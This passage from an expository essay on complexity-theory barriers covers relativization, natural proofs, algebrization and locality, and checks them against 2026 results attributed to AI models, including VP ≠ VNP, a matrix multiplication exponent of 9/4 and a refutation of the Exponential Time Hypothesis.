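2. In 2002 Russell Impagliazzo, Valentine Kabanets and Avi Wigderson proved that if NEXP has polynomial-size circuits, its yes answers have certificates that small circuits can describe. So if the formula is satisfiable, some small circuit W gives the value of the jth variable when given j.
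3. If NEXP lies inside ACC⁰, so does P, and every polynomial-size circuit has an equivalent ACC⁰ circuit. A nondeterministic machine can therefore guess ACC⁰ versions of W and of the circuit that produces the clauses. (It also has to check the second guess, which it does gate by gate with the satisfiability algorithm.)
4. The machine combines the two into a circuit E. Given i, E produces the ith clause, looks up its three variables with W and outputs 1 if the clause is false. The assignment satisfies the formula exactly when E never outputs 1.
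5. E has n inputs plus a number proportional to log n. The satisfiability algorithm tests it in fewer than 2ⁿ/n steps, which contradicts the hierarchy theorem.

An exhaustive search in step 5 would take at least 2ⁿ steps and give no contradiction, which is why an algorithm only slightly faster than exhaustive search is enough to prove a lower bound.

### Which step escapes which barrier

The satisfiability algorithm avoids the relativization barrier because it uses the circuit's internal structure. If the circuit contained an oracle gate, rewriting the other gates would not help, and the algorithm would have to fall back on brute-force search. Access to a polynomial extension of the oracle would not help either, by Aaronson and Wigderson's argument with polynomials of degree 2, so the same step also avoids the algebrization barrier.

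Using the hierarchy theorem avoids the natural proofs barrier, because diagonalization does not need largeness. The barrier may not apply to ACC⁰ anyway, but the same kind of proof could also work against larger classes, where the barrier probably does apply.

Williams showed that NEXP lies outside P/poly if some algorithm can decide whether a circuit with n inputs and polynomially many gates ever outputs 1, and beats 2ⁿ steps by more than any polynomial factor. The algorithm may even assume that the circuit outputs 1 either on no input or on at least half of them. A randomized algorithm solves this easier problem quickly by testing a few random inputs, and most researchers believe that deterministic algorithms can do nearly as well. Most complexity theorists therefore think the required algorithm exists, and no known barrier rules it out, but they do not know how to find it. The theorem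 of Yao, Beigel and Tarui made ACC⁰ circuits simple enough to search, but no similar result is known for general circuits.

Later work has therefore mostly improved other parts of the method. In 2014 Williams extended the lower bound to ACC⁰ circuits with an extra bottom layer of gates that compare a weighted sum of their inputs with a threshold. In 2018 Cody Murray and Williams replaced NEXP with a much smaller class, the problems whose yes answers have certificates of quasi-polynomial length. They did this by proving a version of the result about small witness circuits that works for short running times.

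The method also turns faster algorithms for 3-SAT into lower bounds. Hamid Jahanjou, Eric Miles and Emanuele Viola showed that a deterministic algorithm refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis would give a problem, solvable in exponential time with an NP oracle, that needs circuits of more than linear size. A deterministic algorithm as fast as those of October 2026 would be enough for this lower bound, but not for one against P/poly, because it would be slower than exhaustive search on circuits with, say, n² gates.

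For half a century no one had a superlinear circuit lower bound for a problem in NP, until one came in the autumn of 2026. *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* (Zhou, 2026) recovers such a bound by Weis for circuits whose gates take two inputs, and extends it to SAT under particular encodings. Aaronson and Wigderson had shown that no algebrizing argument can prove a superlinear bound for a problem in NP, so any proof of the SAT bound must include a step that does not algebrize.

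### The determinant and the permanent

The largest advance of 2026 in lower bounds concerns circuits that compute polynomials. The two central examples are functions of an n × n matrix x:

det(x) = Σ sgn(σ) · x₁,σ(1) · x₂,σ(2) ⋯ xₙ,σ(n)

perm(x) = Σ x₁,σ(1) · x₂,σ(2) ⋯ xₙ,σ(n)

Both sums run over all permutations σ of the columns, and sgn(σ) is 1 or −1. For a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc.

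For a 30 × 30 matrix, the determinant and the permanent are each a sum of about 2.7 × 10³² terms. Gaussian elimination finds the determinant in roughly 30³ = 27,000 steps, because adding a multiple of one row to another leaves the determinant unchanged. The same operation can change the permanent, and the best known methods for computing the permanent of an n × n matrix take about 2ⁿ steps, or about a billion for n = 30.

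An *algebraic circuit* builds a polynomial from variables and constants with gates that add and multiply. *Completeness classes in algebraic complexity theory* (2024) recounts that Leslie Valiant introduced two classes of polynomials as analogues of P and NP. VP, the analogue of P, contains the families of polynomials that have polynomially many variables, polynomial degree and polynomial-size algebraic circuits. The determinant is in VP because an algorithm by Stuart Berkowitz computes it without the divisions used in Gaussian elimination.

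VNP contains the polynomials of the form Σ g(x, e), where g is in VP and the sum runs over every way of setting polynomially many extra variables e to 0 or 1. The extra variables correspond to the certificate in NP, but the sum adds up the results for all certificates instead of asking whether one of them works. To write the permanent this way, let e be an n × n matrix of zeros and ones and take

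g(x, e) = ∏ (1 − eᵢⱼ · eₖₗ) · ∏ (eᵢ₁xᵢ₁ + eᵢ₂xᵢ₂ + … + eᵢₙxᵢₙ).

The first product runs over all pairs of different positions in the same row or column, and it is 0 if e has a 1 at both positions of any pair. The second runs over the rows i, and it is 0 if some row of e has no 1. Only matrices with exactly one 1 in each row and column remain in the sum. These are the permutation matrices, and each contributes its term of the permanent.

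Valiant proved that the permanent is complete for VNP over any field in which 1 + 1 ≠ 0. (If 1 + 1 = 0, then 1 = −1 and the permanent equals the determinant.) So VP = VNP over such a field if and only if the permanent has polynomial-size circuits. *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (2026) instead uses the permanent's sum restricted to permutations that form a single cycle on all n elements. This polynomial is VNP-complete over every field.

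Before November, the known lower bounds for the permanent were small. OpenAI's *Ten Advances in Mathematics and Theoretical Computer Science*, a collection of results that an internal model produced in the summer of 2026, includes a proof that circuits without division need at least about n² log log n gates to compute the permanent of an n × n matrix. Reading the n² input variables already takes about n² gates, so the bound is higher only by a factor of log log n, which is 4 when n = 65,536. Aaronson (2026), in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, nevertheless called it the one of the ten results that excited him most.

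For *formulas*, which are circuits that use each intermediate result only once, the same collection gives a bound of about n⁴/log n. *A super-cubic lower bound for the formula size of the permanent*, a paper on Anthropic's website, proves the same bound over fields such as the rational numbers by a method that goes back to Eduard Nechiporuk and K. Kalorkoti. The method divides the variables into blocks and, for each block, treats the permanent as a polynomial in that block's variables, with coefficients that are polynomials in the other variables. Up to a constant factor, the block's variables must appear in the formula at least as many times as there are algebraically independent coefficients, meaning coefficients that no polynomial equation relates.

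The paper shows that a block of about log n matrix entries, all in different rows and columns, has about n² independent coefficients. There are about n²/log n blocks, so the total is about n⁴/log n. The method cannot do much better, because a block of b variables has at most 2ᵇ coefficients, and no block can have more than n² independent ones. Smaller blocks therefore have too few coefficients, and using larger blocks does not raise the n² limit.

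### The proofs that VP ≠ VNP

On 23 November 2026 Anthropic published a proof that VP ≠ VNP, and OpenAI published another a few hours later. Both companies' models also wrote proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. According to Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the two papers give these lower bounds on the circuit size of the permanent:

- Anthropic: exp(Ω((log n)^(4/3)))
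- OpenAI: exp(Ω((log n)^(5/4)))

The Ω hides a constant factor in the exponent. If we ignore it and take logarithms to base 2, Anthropic's bound is n raised to the power (log n)^(1/3). The exponent grows slowly but without limit, so the bound exceeds every polynomial. For n = 2⁶⁴ the exponent is 4, compared with about 2.8 in OpenAI's bound, and it reaches 10 only when n = 2¹⁰⁰⁰. The best known circuits have size about 2ⁿ.

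Anthropic's bound implies that if the permanent of a matrix is rewritten as the determinant of a larger one whose entries are variables, constants or simple linear combinations of them, the larger matrix must have more than polynomially many rows. Researchers in geometric complexity theory, a programme based on algebraic geometry, set out to prove this first, but neither proof uses their approach. The result also confirms a suspicion that *The Algebraic Cost of a Boolean Sum* (2025) describes: the determinant is not VNP-complete, so Valiant's completeness proof for the permanent must fail when the determinant takes its place.

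*VP ≠ VNP* (Fortnow 2026, Computational Complexity) explains that Anthropic's proof uses a rank argument for one of its two cases and a diagonalization for the other.

Rank arguments are the standard way to prove algebraic lower bounds. For the inner product x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + xₙyₙ, the coefficients of the terms xᵢyⱼ form a table with a row for each xᵢ and a column for each yⱼ. The table has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its rank is n. A product of a linear form in x and a linear form in y gives a table of rank 1. The rank of a sum is at most the sum of the ranks, so writing the inner product as a sum of such products requires at least n of them.

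However, high rank alone doesn't show that a polynomial is hard, because small general circuits can compute polynomials of high rank. Zhou gives the example of multiplying m inner products of length n that have no variables in common. If all the x variables are on one side of the table and all the y variables are on the other, the rank is nᵐ, which is a million for n = 10 and m = 6. But a circuit can compute each of these inner products with 19 gates and multiply the six results with 5 more, for a total of 119.

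Anthropic's proof decides which case applies by using a variant of the *asymptotic spectrum*, which Volker Strassen developed for tensors (tables of numbers with any fixed number of dimensions). A *spectral point* assigns a number to every tensor in a way that respects the natural ways of adding, multiplying and simplifying tensors. Strassen proved that, for large n, n copies of a tensor T can be obtained from slightly more than n copies of a tensor U if and only if no spectral point gives T a larger number than U. This suits a proof by cases, because either an efficient construction exists or some spectral point rules it out.

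Aaronson describes both companies' papers as a "highly nontrivial" compression followed by a diagonalization. Diagonalization alone doesn't have enough resources here, much as it doesn't for NP, and the compression presumably makes up the difference.

### A second route through tensors

Zhou proves VP ≠ VNP in a different way, which is easier to describe. A tensor with k dimensions of length n gives a polynomial in kn variables, with one term for each entry of the table. Some of the polynomials come from graphs. Put an independent label on each edge of a graph with k points, and let each point contribute a variable that depends on the labels of the edges meeting there. For a triangle, this gives

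Σ aᵢⱼ · bⱼₗ · cₗᵢ,

where each of the labels i, j and l appears on two of the three variables. The sum is the trace of a product of three matrices, so this is the tensor for matrix multiplication. OpenAI's papers of 24 November fixed its exponent at exactly 9/4, meaning that multiplying two q × q matrices takes about q^(9/4) operations.

Any coefficient of a graph polynomial is easy to compute, so these polynomials are in VNP. If VP equalled VNP, they would all have circuits of size at most (kn)ᶜ for a single constant c, so for every fixed k the size would grow no faster than nᶜ. But Zhou shows that the worst graph tensors with k dimensions need an exponent of at least about √k, which contradicts this bound once k is large enough. The exponent needed is also at most about k/√(log k), even for tensors that do not come from graphs.

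Rank alone could not have given these lower bounds. Zhou proves that, for even k, a k-dimensional tensor with circuit size C asymptotically has rank at most C^(k/2). The largest possible rank is n^(k/2), so even a tensor of maximal rank is only guaranteed to need circuits of size about n. Zhou instead gets the lower bounds by constructing spectral points geometrically, treating the dimensions of the tensor as sites in a space and the numbers assigned to shared labels as distances between them.

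### What the proofs leave open about barriers and P versus NP

Aaronson thinks that the companies' proofs, like Williams' theorem, evade the natural proofs barrier because they use diagonalization. He expects there is also an explanation of how they evade an algebraic version of relativization, but writes that he does not yet know it. The first reader to comment asked whether such a barrier exists. An oracle for algebraic circuits would presumably be an extra gate that computes some fixed polynomial. To apply the test, one would have to find a gate that makes VP and VNP equal, then look for the step in the proofs that fails when that gate is added.

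Many experts saw VP ≠ VNP as a prerequisite for P ≠ NP, according to Quanta Magazine's column *Transformation*. In 2000 Peter Bürgisser proved that if VP equals VNP over the complex numbers, then every problem in NP has polynomial-size Boolean circuits. His proof assumed the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which Anthropic has since proved. Any proof that NP is not contained in P/poly would therefore also prove VP ≠ VNP over the complex numbers.

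The converse does not hold. One of Fortnow's two reasons why the new result falls short of P ≠ NP is that its Boolean counterpart would be weaker than NP ⊄ P/poly. Every polynomial in VP has a circuit of depth about (log n)², so the counterpart would show only that Boolean circuits of polynomial size and that depth cannot count the solutions to NP problems.

The second is that VP ≠ VNP does not imply even this counterpart, because algebraic circuits could be much weaker than Boolean ones. An algebraic circuit has to produce a particular polynomial by adding and multiplying, while a Boolean circuit can use the individual bits of its input and only has to output the right values. Fortnow compares deciding whether an AND of ORs is ever true, which is NP-complete, with deciding whether an algebraic circuit of polynomial degree computes a nonzero polynomial. The latter is easy with randomness,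 since a nonzero polynomial is rarely zero at a random point. A method that works against algebraic circuits may therefore not work against Boolean ones.

Researchers interviewed by New Scientist took a similar view, according to the Chinese news report *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026). Tom Gur of Cambridge said the proofs go far beyond earlier techniques, and Varun Kanade of Oxford said P versus NP will still need new methods.

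### Algebraic natural proofs

In 2017 Michael Forbes, Amir Shpilka and Ben Lee Volk proposed a version of the natural proofs barrier for algebraic circuits. Joshua Grochow, Mrinal Kumar, Michael Saks and Shubhangi Saraf independently did the same that year.

Here is a small example of a natural proof. Suppose the "easy" polynomials are the squares of linear forms in x and y. A polynomial ax² + bxy + cy² with complex coefficients is such a square exactly when b² − 4ac = 0. For the polynomial xy, b² − 4ac is 1, so xy is not easy.

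An *algebraic natural proof* uses a nonzero polynomial D in the coefficients of other polynomials. D is 0 on the coefficients of every polynomial with small circuits, but not on those of the target polynomial. D must also have circuits of size polynomial in the number of coefficients, which corresponds to constructivity. Largeness follows because a nonzero polynomial is nonzero at almost every point. Rank arguments have this form because if a matrix of coefficients has rank at least r, the determinant of some r × r submatrix is nonzero, and determinants have small circuits.

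Garlík and colleagues note that many, but not all, of the known algebraic lower bounds are natural in this sense. The exceptions include arguments that bound the rank of a tensor without bounding the rank of tensors arbitrarily close to it. If D is 0 on a set of tensors, it is also 0 on every limit of tensors in the set, so an algebraic natural proof cannot separate such a limit from the set.

The barrier would be that no suitable D exists for VP. Decades of work on cryptography support the corresponding claim for Boolean circuits, but no similar evidence exists for algebraic circuits. The barrier would follow from the assumption that the coefficients of polynomials with small circuits can serve as test points that detect every nonzero polynomial with small circuits. But this assumption is equivalent to the barrier, as Garlík and colleagues point out, so it gives no independent reason to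 believe the barrier.

In 2020 Prerona Chatterjee and colleagues found that suitable polynomials D do exist for the members of VP and VNP whose coefficients are small integers. But in 2022 Kumar and colleagues proved that none exists for the whole of VNP if the permanent needs circuits of exponential size. The November bounds are far below exponential, and the 2022 result concerns VNP instead of VP.

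So it is not clear that the algebraic natural proofs barrier ever blocked a proof of VP ≠ VNP. If the barrier holds, a diagonalization argument could avoid it. If it does not, a proof that uses rank alone may still be possible, and finding one would show that the diagonalization in the November proofs was convenient but not necessary.

### Hardness magnification and the locality barrier

Another approach is to look for problems where a weak lower bound would imply a strong one. Igor Oliveira and Rahul Santhanam named this *hardness magnification* in 2018. The main example is the *minimum circuit size problem*, which is to decide whether a Boolean function, given by its truth table of length N, has a circuit with at most s gates.

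An argument by Dylan McKay, Cody Murray and Williams shows how magnification works. Suppose that NP is contained in P/poly. An algorithm reads the truth table one bit at a time, keeping a circuit with at most s gates that agrees with every bit so far. When the next bit arrives, the algorithm looks for a circuit with at most s gates that agrees with the current one on all earlier inputs and outputs the new bit on the new input. If there is none, the answer to the problem is no.

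Each update depends only on the current circuit, the position and the new bit, so its input has length polynomial in s. Computing the update is a problem in the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, and if NP has polynomial-size circuits, so does every problem in that level. In that case, the whole computation takes about N updates, each done by a circuit of size polynomial in s.

If s grows more slowly than every fixed power of N, the total is less than N^1.01 for large N. A proof that the problem needs circuits of size N^1.01 would therefore show that NP is not contained in P/poly. Lijie Chen, Ce Jin and Williams later found a similar effect for every problem in NP with few enough yes answers at each length. (SAT has too many, so the superlinear bound from 2026 is not magnified in this way.)

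A bound of N^1.01 sounds within reach, and researchers have proved bounds close to N² for versions of the problem when circuits are restricted to formulas. The natural proofs barrier is not an obvious obstacle either. Chen, Hirahara and colleagues showed in *Beyond Natural Proofs* (2020) that for some versions of the problem, the lower bound needed for magnification would imply that natural proofs against P/poly do not exist.

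The same paper identified a different obstacle, the *locality barrier*. Without assuming anything about NP, we can carry out the computation above with circuits that use about N special gates for the updates, each with few inputs compared with N. So the lower bound is false for circuits with such gates. But many known lower-bound proofs remain valid when a circuit may contain arbitrary gates with few inputs. A random restriction, for example, usually fixes most of the inputs to such a gate, whatever the gate computes. A proof of the bound that magnification needs cannot be of this kind, because a proof that still works with these gates would prove something false.

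This is the argument behind relativization, except that the oracle answers only short questions. It is also unconditional. A successful proof would have to use some fact about AND, OR and NOT gates that fails for arbitrary gates with few inputs.

### Lower bounds that weak theories cannot prove

Identifying which axioms a lower bound requires can make barriers more precise, as axiomatizing relativizing arguments did. *Bounded arithmetic* is the study of fragments of Peano arithmetic restricted to reasoning about concepts of limited computational complexity. Cook's theory PV, for instance, corresponds to polynomial-time reasoning, and in 1995 Razborov showed that it can prove many of the known circuit lower bounds.

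A related approach turns lower bounds into statements of propositional logic. Given a function f of n variables and a size s, the variables of a formula describe a circuit with s gates, and the formula states that this circuit computes f incorrectly on at least one of the 2ⁿ inputs. The formula is always true exactly when f has no circuit of size s. Its length is about that of f's truth table times a polynomial in s, so a proof counts as short if its length is polynomial in the length of the truth table. This is close to the constructivity condition on natural properties.

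Jan Krajíček and Razborov conjectured that *Extended Frege*, a proof system with the usual rules of propositional logic plus abbreviations, has no polynomial-size proof of a superpolynomial circuit lower bound for any Boolean function, however hard. Extended Frege is the propositional counterpart of PV, so if the conjecture is true, a proof that NP ⊄ P/poly needs concepts beyond polynomial time.

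Garlík and colleagues carried this question over to algebraic circuits. They considered three levels of reasoning:

| System | What it can do | Algebraic lower bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomial Calculus Resolution | Handles polynomials written out as lists of terms | No short proof of any superpolynomial bound |
| Constant-depth Ideal Proof System | Handles polynomials given by constant-depth circuits | No short proofs even for constant-depth circuits, if a statement about tensor rank is hard to prove |
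| VNC² | Can reason about determinants and matrix rank | Proves the known bounds for constant-depth circuits |

The first result is unconditional, but it concerns a weak proof system. That system has no short proof that a matrix of high rank is not the product of two narrow ones. A reduction turns a short proof of any circuit lower bound into a short proof of this fact, so the system has no short proof of any circuit lower bound either.

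The third result covers the strongest general method before November 2026. In 2021 Nutan Limaye, Srikanth Srinivasan and Sébastien Tavenas used rank to prove that constant-depth algebraic circuits for the permanent need superpolynomial size, and Forbes extended this to finite fields. Garlík and colleagues showed that the whole argument can be carried out in VNC². They had to formalize facts about the irrational number 1/√2, which the original proof uses to choose how many variables to put in each block.

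They then consider an algebraic version of the conjecture, which states that VNC² cannot prove superpolynomial lower bounds for general algebraic circuits. If it is true, no extension of the rank method that stays within VNC² could have proved VP ≠ VNP, and the November proofs must contain a step that cannot be carried out in VNC². The Lean proofs do not settle whether they contain such a step, because Lean's logic is far stronger than any of these theories. Someone would have to work out which axioms the compression and the diagonalization need. If VNC² is enough, the algebraic conjecture is false.

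## What barriers have and have not foretold

A barrier result shows that certain techniques cannot prove a certain statement. It does not imply that the statement is false, that a proof is a long way off, or that a proof will need a new kind of idea, though people often infer these things. Even the last inference can be wrong, because known techniques may succeed in combination, as in Williams' proof about ACC⁰. Many of the relevant open problems now have answers, most of them since October 2026, so we can check how often each inference has been right.

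### Reading the truth off a random oracle

In 1981 Charles Bennett and John Gill proposed using random oracles to predict how complexity classes are related when there is no oracle. A random oracle includes or excludes each string according to a coin flip. Bennett and Gill proved that, relative to such an oracle, P differs from NP and P equals BPP with probability 1.

Almost every question of this kind has a definite answer. Changing the oracle on finitely many strings does not affect how two classes compare, since a program can store the exceptions. By a standard theorem of probability, a property that such changes do not affect holds with probability 0 or 1.

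Bennett and Gill conjectured that whatever holds for almost every oracle also holds without one. This *random oracle hypothesis* was appealing because a random oracle, unlike those that Baker, Gill and Solovay built, has no structure designed to favour one answer. Its predictions about P, NP and BPP also match what most theorists believe.

The theorem IP = PSPACE refuted the random oracle hypothesis, which held that any relationship between complexity classes that holds relative to a random oracle with probability 1 also holds without an oracle. With probability 1, some coNP problem has no interactive proof relative to a random oracle. Every coNP problem lies in PSPACE, with or without an oracle, so IP and PSPACE differ relative to such an oracle, even though they are equal without one.

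The oracle evidence therefore pointed to the wrong answer. It was also a poor guide to timing, since the proof that coNP has interactive proofs came only three years after Fortnow and Sipser's oracle. But that proof did need arithmetization, a technique that relativizing arguments lack.

### A closed route in geometric complexity theory

Ketan Mulmuley and Milind Sohoni launched geometric complexity theory in 2001 to show that rewriting the permanent of an m × m matrix as the determinant of an n × n matrix requires n to grow faster than every polynomial in m.

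The plan relies on symmetry. Linear changes of variables turn the determinant into a large family of polynomials, and they turn the permanent, padded to have the same degree, into another. If the padded permanent belonged to the determinant's family or its limits, so would the rest of the permanent's family. Each family has algebraic building blocks, the irreducible representations of the group of variable changes, and every block that occurs for the permanent would then also occur for the determinant. A single block that occurs only for the permanent would therefore prove that this n is too small.

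In 2016 Peter Bürgisser, Christian Ikenmeyer and Greta Panova proved that no such block exists once n is at least m²⁵. Looking for missing blocks therefore cannot prove a bound larger than every polynomial. Their theorem left open the subtler approach of looking for a block that occurs more often for the permanent than for the determinant.

The bound itself was true, and it took ten more years to prove. The best lower bound on n was quadratic in m until October 2026, when OpenAI proved a cubic one, which Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, lists among that month's results. The proofs of VP ≠ VNP in November then gave a bound larger than every polynomial. (If we ignore the hidden constant, Anthropic's bound overtakes m²⁵ at m = 2^15,625.)

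Neither company's proof uses geometric complexity theory. The 2016 theorem gave researchers good reason to stop looking for missing blocks, but it didn't indicate which approach would lead to a proof.

### Matrix multiplication: comparing the limits with the answer

For matrix multiplication, the limits on methods are numbers, so we can compare them with the true exponent, ω. This is the smallest power for which two n × n matrices can be multiplied in about n^ω operations. The schoolbook method gives an upper bound of 3, and Strassen's 1969 algorithm lowers it to 2.81. The product has n² entries, so ω is at least 2. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, notes that many researchers expected it to be exactly 2.

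From 1990 until this year, every record upper bound on the matrix multiplication exponent came from refining Strassen's *laser method* and applying it to a family of tensors introduced by Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd. The refinements lowered the bound only from 2.3755 to 2.371177 (Li 2026, *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent*).

Several theorems explained why progress had been so slow. In 2015 Andris Ambainis, Yuval Filmus and François Le Gall showed that a broad generalization of the laser method, applied to the same tensors, cannot go below 2.3078. In 2018 Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams defined much more general methods and showed that one of them cannot reach 2 with these tensors. Alman then proved that even the most general of these methods cannot get below 2.16805 with them.

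Matthias Christandl, Péter Vrana and Jeroen Zuiddam gave a general reason. These methods turn ordinary multiplications into copies of some tensor, then turn the copies into a matrix multiplication. Suppose that, on average over many copies, each copy takes R multiplications to make but can be converted back into only Q independent ones. The method then cannot give an exponent below 2 · log R / log Q. For example, if R = 8 and Q = 4, the limit is 3.

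OpenAI got past the 2015 limit with a new way of combining pieces of a tensor. We can see the idea in the tensor that Strassen used when he introduced the laser method. It represents the task of computing the q sums

x₀yᵢ + xᵢy₀, for i = 1, …, q.

Done separately, these take 2q multiplications. But for any small number λ,

(x₀ + λxᵢ)(y₀ + λyᵢ) = x₀y₀ + λ(x₀yᵢ + xᵢy₀) + λ²xᵢyᵢ.

If we subtract x₀y₀ and divide by λ, we get the desired sum with an error of λxᵢyᵢ, which we can make as small as we like. So q + 1 multiplications are enough.

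The sums resemble the product of the row (x₀, y₀) and a matrix with two rows of length q, but y₀ and the xᵢ are on the wrong sides. A method for multiplying two matrices has to keep the entries of one separate from those of the other, and these sums mix them. An efficient way to compute the sums therefore does not directly give a fast algorithm for multiplying matrices.

Strassen's laser method works around the problem by throwing away enough terms that the remaining ones form separate matrix products. As Li explains, this replaces the inequality one would like to have, 2^ω · q^ω ≤ (q + 1)³, with a weaker one:

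2² · q^ω ≤ (q + 1)³.

With q = 5 this gives ω < 2.479. Li's *untwisting lemma*, which he extracts from OpenAI's papers, shows that the stronger inequality is true after all, because the mismatch becomes negligible when we combine many copies. With q = 3 the stronger inequality gives 6^ω ≤ 64, so ω < 2.322. A single application of the lemma to Strassen's old tensor gives a better bound than any obtained from the Coppersmith–Winograd tensors in over three decades.

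OpenAI applied the idea to the smallest Coppersmith–Winograd tensor and obtained 2.258, which is below the 2015 limit of 2.3078. That limit covered these tensors but not this way of analysing them. OpenAI then used the tensors for multiplying polynomials to obtain 2.25. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, turned the argument into an explicit algorithm, but its constants are far too large for practical use.

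Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026) point out in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* that the limit of Christandl, Vrana and Zuiddam has almost no effect on polynomial multiplication. Multiplying two polynomials with *a* coefficients each takes 2*a* − 1 multiplications and can be converted back into at least *a* independent multiplications. The limit is therefore at most 2.21 for *a* = 1,000, and it approaches 2 as *a* grows.

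On 22 October, Amanov and colleagues also proved a limit of their own. They listed the steps the new proof uses and constructed a function that assigns a number to each tensor involved. None of the steps can produce a tensor with a larger number than the one it started from. A set of r separate multiplications has the number r, and multiplication of n × n matrices has the number n^(9/4), so any algorithm found using only these steps needs at least n^(9/4) multiplications. This would be a lower bound for all algorithms if no legitimate step could increase the number, but Amanov and colleagues did not know whether that is true.

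On 24 November OpenAI proved by a different argument that no algorithm can beat an exponent of 9/4. In Maier's account, the proof assumes that some algorithm can, and uses it repeatedly to compress networks of small tensors that test whether the words in a list are all different. Enough rounds would compress the networks further than a separate theorem allows. For every n, multiplying n × n matrices therefore takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions. Earlier bounds, such as Markus Bläser's 2.5n², were only multiples of n². The new bound overtakes his at n = 625.

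| Method | Proved limit | Best exponent obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Generalized laser method with Coppersmith–Winograd tensors | 2.3078 | 2.371177 |
| Most general known method with the same tensors | 2.16805 | 2.258 |
| OpenAI's October steps with polynomial multiplication | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Any algorithm | 2.25 | 2.25 |

The 2015 limit was 0.058 above the true value, so it described a real weakness of the laser method. Alman's limit was 0.082 below the true value, so no method could have reached it. The October limit was exactly right, but nobody could tell at the time whether it reflected the problem itself or only the proof.

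Someone who took the earlier limits as evidence that ω is greater than 2 would have been right, but not for a good reason, because the theorems concerned particular tensors and did not cover polynomial multiplication. The new lower bound explains why nobody reached 2. Maier suggests that it also explains why decades of work stalled near 2.37, but the gap between 2.37 and 2.25 was due to the method.

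### The Unique Games Conjecture

Subhash Khot proposed the Unique Games Conjecture in 2002. It concerns systems of equations of the form xᵢ − xⱼ = b modulo a prime p. If some assignment satisfies every equation, we can find one easily by choosing a value for one variable and solving for the others. The conjecture states that if we know only that some assignment satisfies 99% of the equations, it is NP-hard to find one that satisfies even 1%, provided p is large enough.

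Many researchers doubted the Unique Games Conjecture. In 2010 Sanjeev Arora, Boaz Barak and David Steurer found an algorithm for the unique games problem that takes far less than exponential time, which some took as a sign that the problem was not NP-hard. OpenAI proved the conjecture in a paper released on 6 October 2026. Fortnow's catalogue, *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), also lists direct proofs of some of the conjecture's best-known consequences. One shows that it is NP-hard to approximate the smallest vertex cover of a network (a set of points that touches every link) within any fixed factor below 2.

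The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, read the proof that night. Her husband, Aaronson, published messages in which she complained that the paper cites earlier work without explaining why it applies "despite impossibility results". She also wrote that the proof introduces a completely new code.

Codes matter here because a proof of this kind writes each variable's value as a long string that a test can check by reading a few bits. The string is the truth table of a function of k bits. A *noise test* picks a random input, flips each of its bits with a small probability, say 1%, and checks whether the function's output stays the same.

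The *long code* represents the number i by the function that outputs its ith input bit. This function passes the noise test 99% of the time, but writing it out for k input bits takes 2ᵏ bits, and the code can represent only k values. The *Hadamard code* represents each value by the parity of a set of input bits, which allows 2ᵏ values at the same length. But a parity of 100 bits passes the test only about 57% of the time, barely above chance. A noise test therefore seems unsuitable for the Hadamard code, yet Moshkovitz describes the new construction as "Hadamard with a noise test" in a talk abstract reproduced by Aaronson (2026) in *Archive for the ‘Complexity’ Category*.

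Of these cases, this one best supports the view that limits on known tools call for a new idea, but the support is incomplete because Moshkovitz thinks a proof using a more natural code may also exist.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis in 1999, according to 许 (2026), *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*. The evidence that 3-SAT takes exponential time was the record of failed attempts to find a faster algorithm. Beame (2024), *ETH, SETH and Fine-Grained Complexity, Lifting*, wrote that after more than 50 years the best algorithms "barely improve on brute force", and that it seemed reasonable to think they reflect the true difficulty.

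The algorithm that refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 takes time 2^(O(n log log n / √log n)) for n variables, and no barrier had applied to it. The barriers did apply to a proof of the hypothesis, which would also have proved P ≠ NP. Anyone who said the hypothesis lacked a proof because it was true but hard to prove was mistaken.

The refutation changes nothing in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm is an ordinary exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, and no computer could store a larger input. Decades of experiments with real formulas could therefore never have revealed that the hypothesis was false.

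Two other conjectures of the same kind were disproved that month. For about half a century, researchers had believed that finding three numbers in a list of n that add up to zero takes about n² steps, and that finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in an n-point network takes about n³. Alman and Vassilevska Williams, who had proved limits on matrix multiplication methods in 2018, published algorithms that take about n^1.9992 and n^2.9995 steps. The crucial idea came from an Anthropic model.

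These conjectures rested only on a long history of failure, not on a theorem. A barrier is more durable evidence because it remains true after someone gets past it. For example, the laser method still cannot go below 2.3078 with the Coppersmith–Winograd tensors.

### Would long failure by AI systems count as evidence?

Gasarch asks whether we could safely assume that known techniques are not enough to solve a problem if AI systems fail to solve it within ten years. He answers "Probably not", because AI systems may never find all the connections between different parts of mathematics, and companies may lose interest in the subject before they have tried.

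The first results show that little can be inferred from short attempts. OpenAI tried its model on about 4,000 problems for the October release and solved roughly 10% of them, with about three hours of heavy computation per solved problem. Aaronson pointed out that P ≠ NP, P = BPP and NEXP ⊄ P/poly were missing from the results, "surely not for lack of trying". The Riemann hypothesis was also missing, but Anthropic's proof of it appeared the following month.

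Algebrizing techniques cannot prove any of the three statements that Aaronson named. (P = BPP would imply P = RP, which is on Aaronson and Wigderson's list of such statements.) So the barrier picked out problems that the model did not solve. But these are among the most famous open problems in the field, and they might have gone unsolved even if nobody had defined algebrization. Another statement on Aaronson and Wigderson's list, that some problem in NP needs circuits of more than linear size, was proved in the autumn.

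We would learn more from a ten-year failure than from a three-hour one, but a list of failed attempts doesn't show what a successful proof must do differently. A researcher can see that from a barrier, because it identifies which techniques fail and usually shows why.

### Two forecasts for P versus NP

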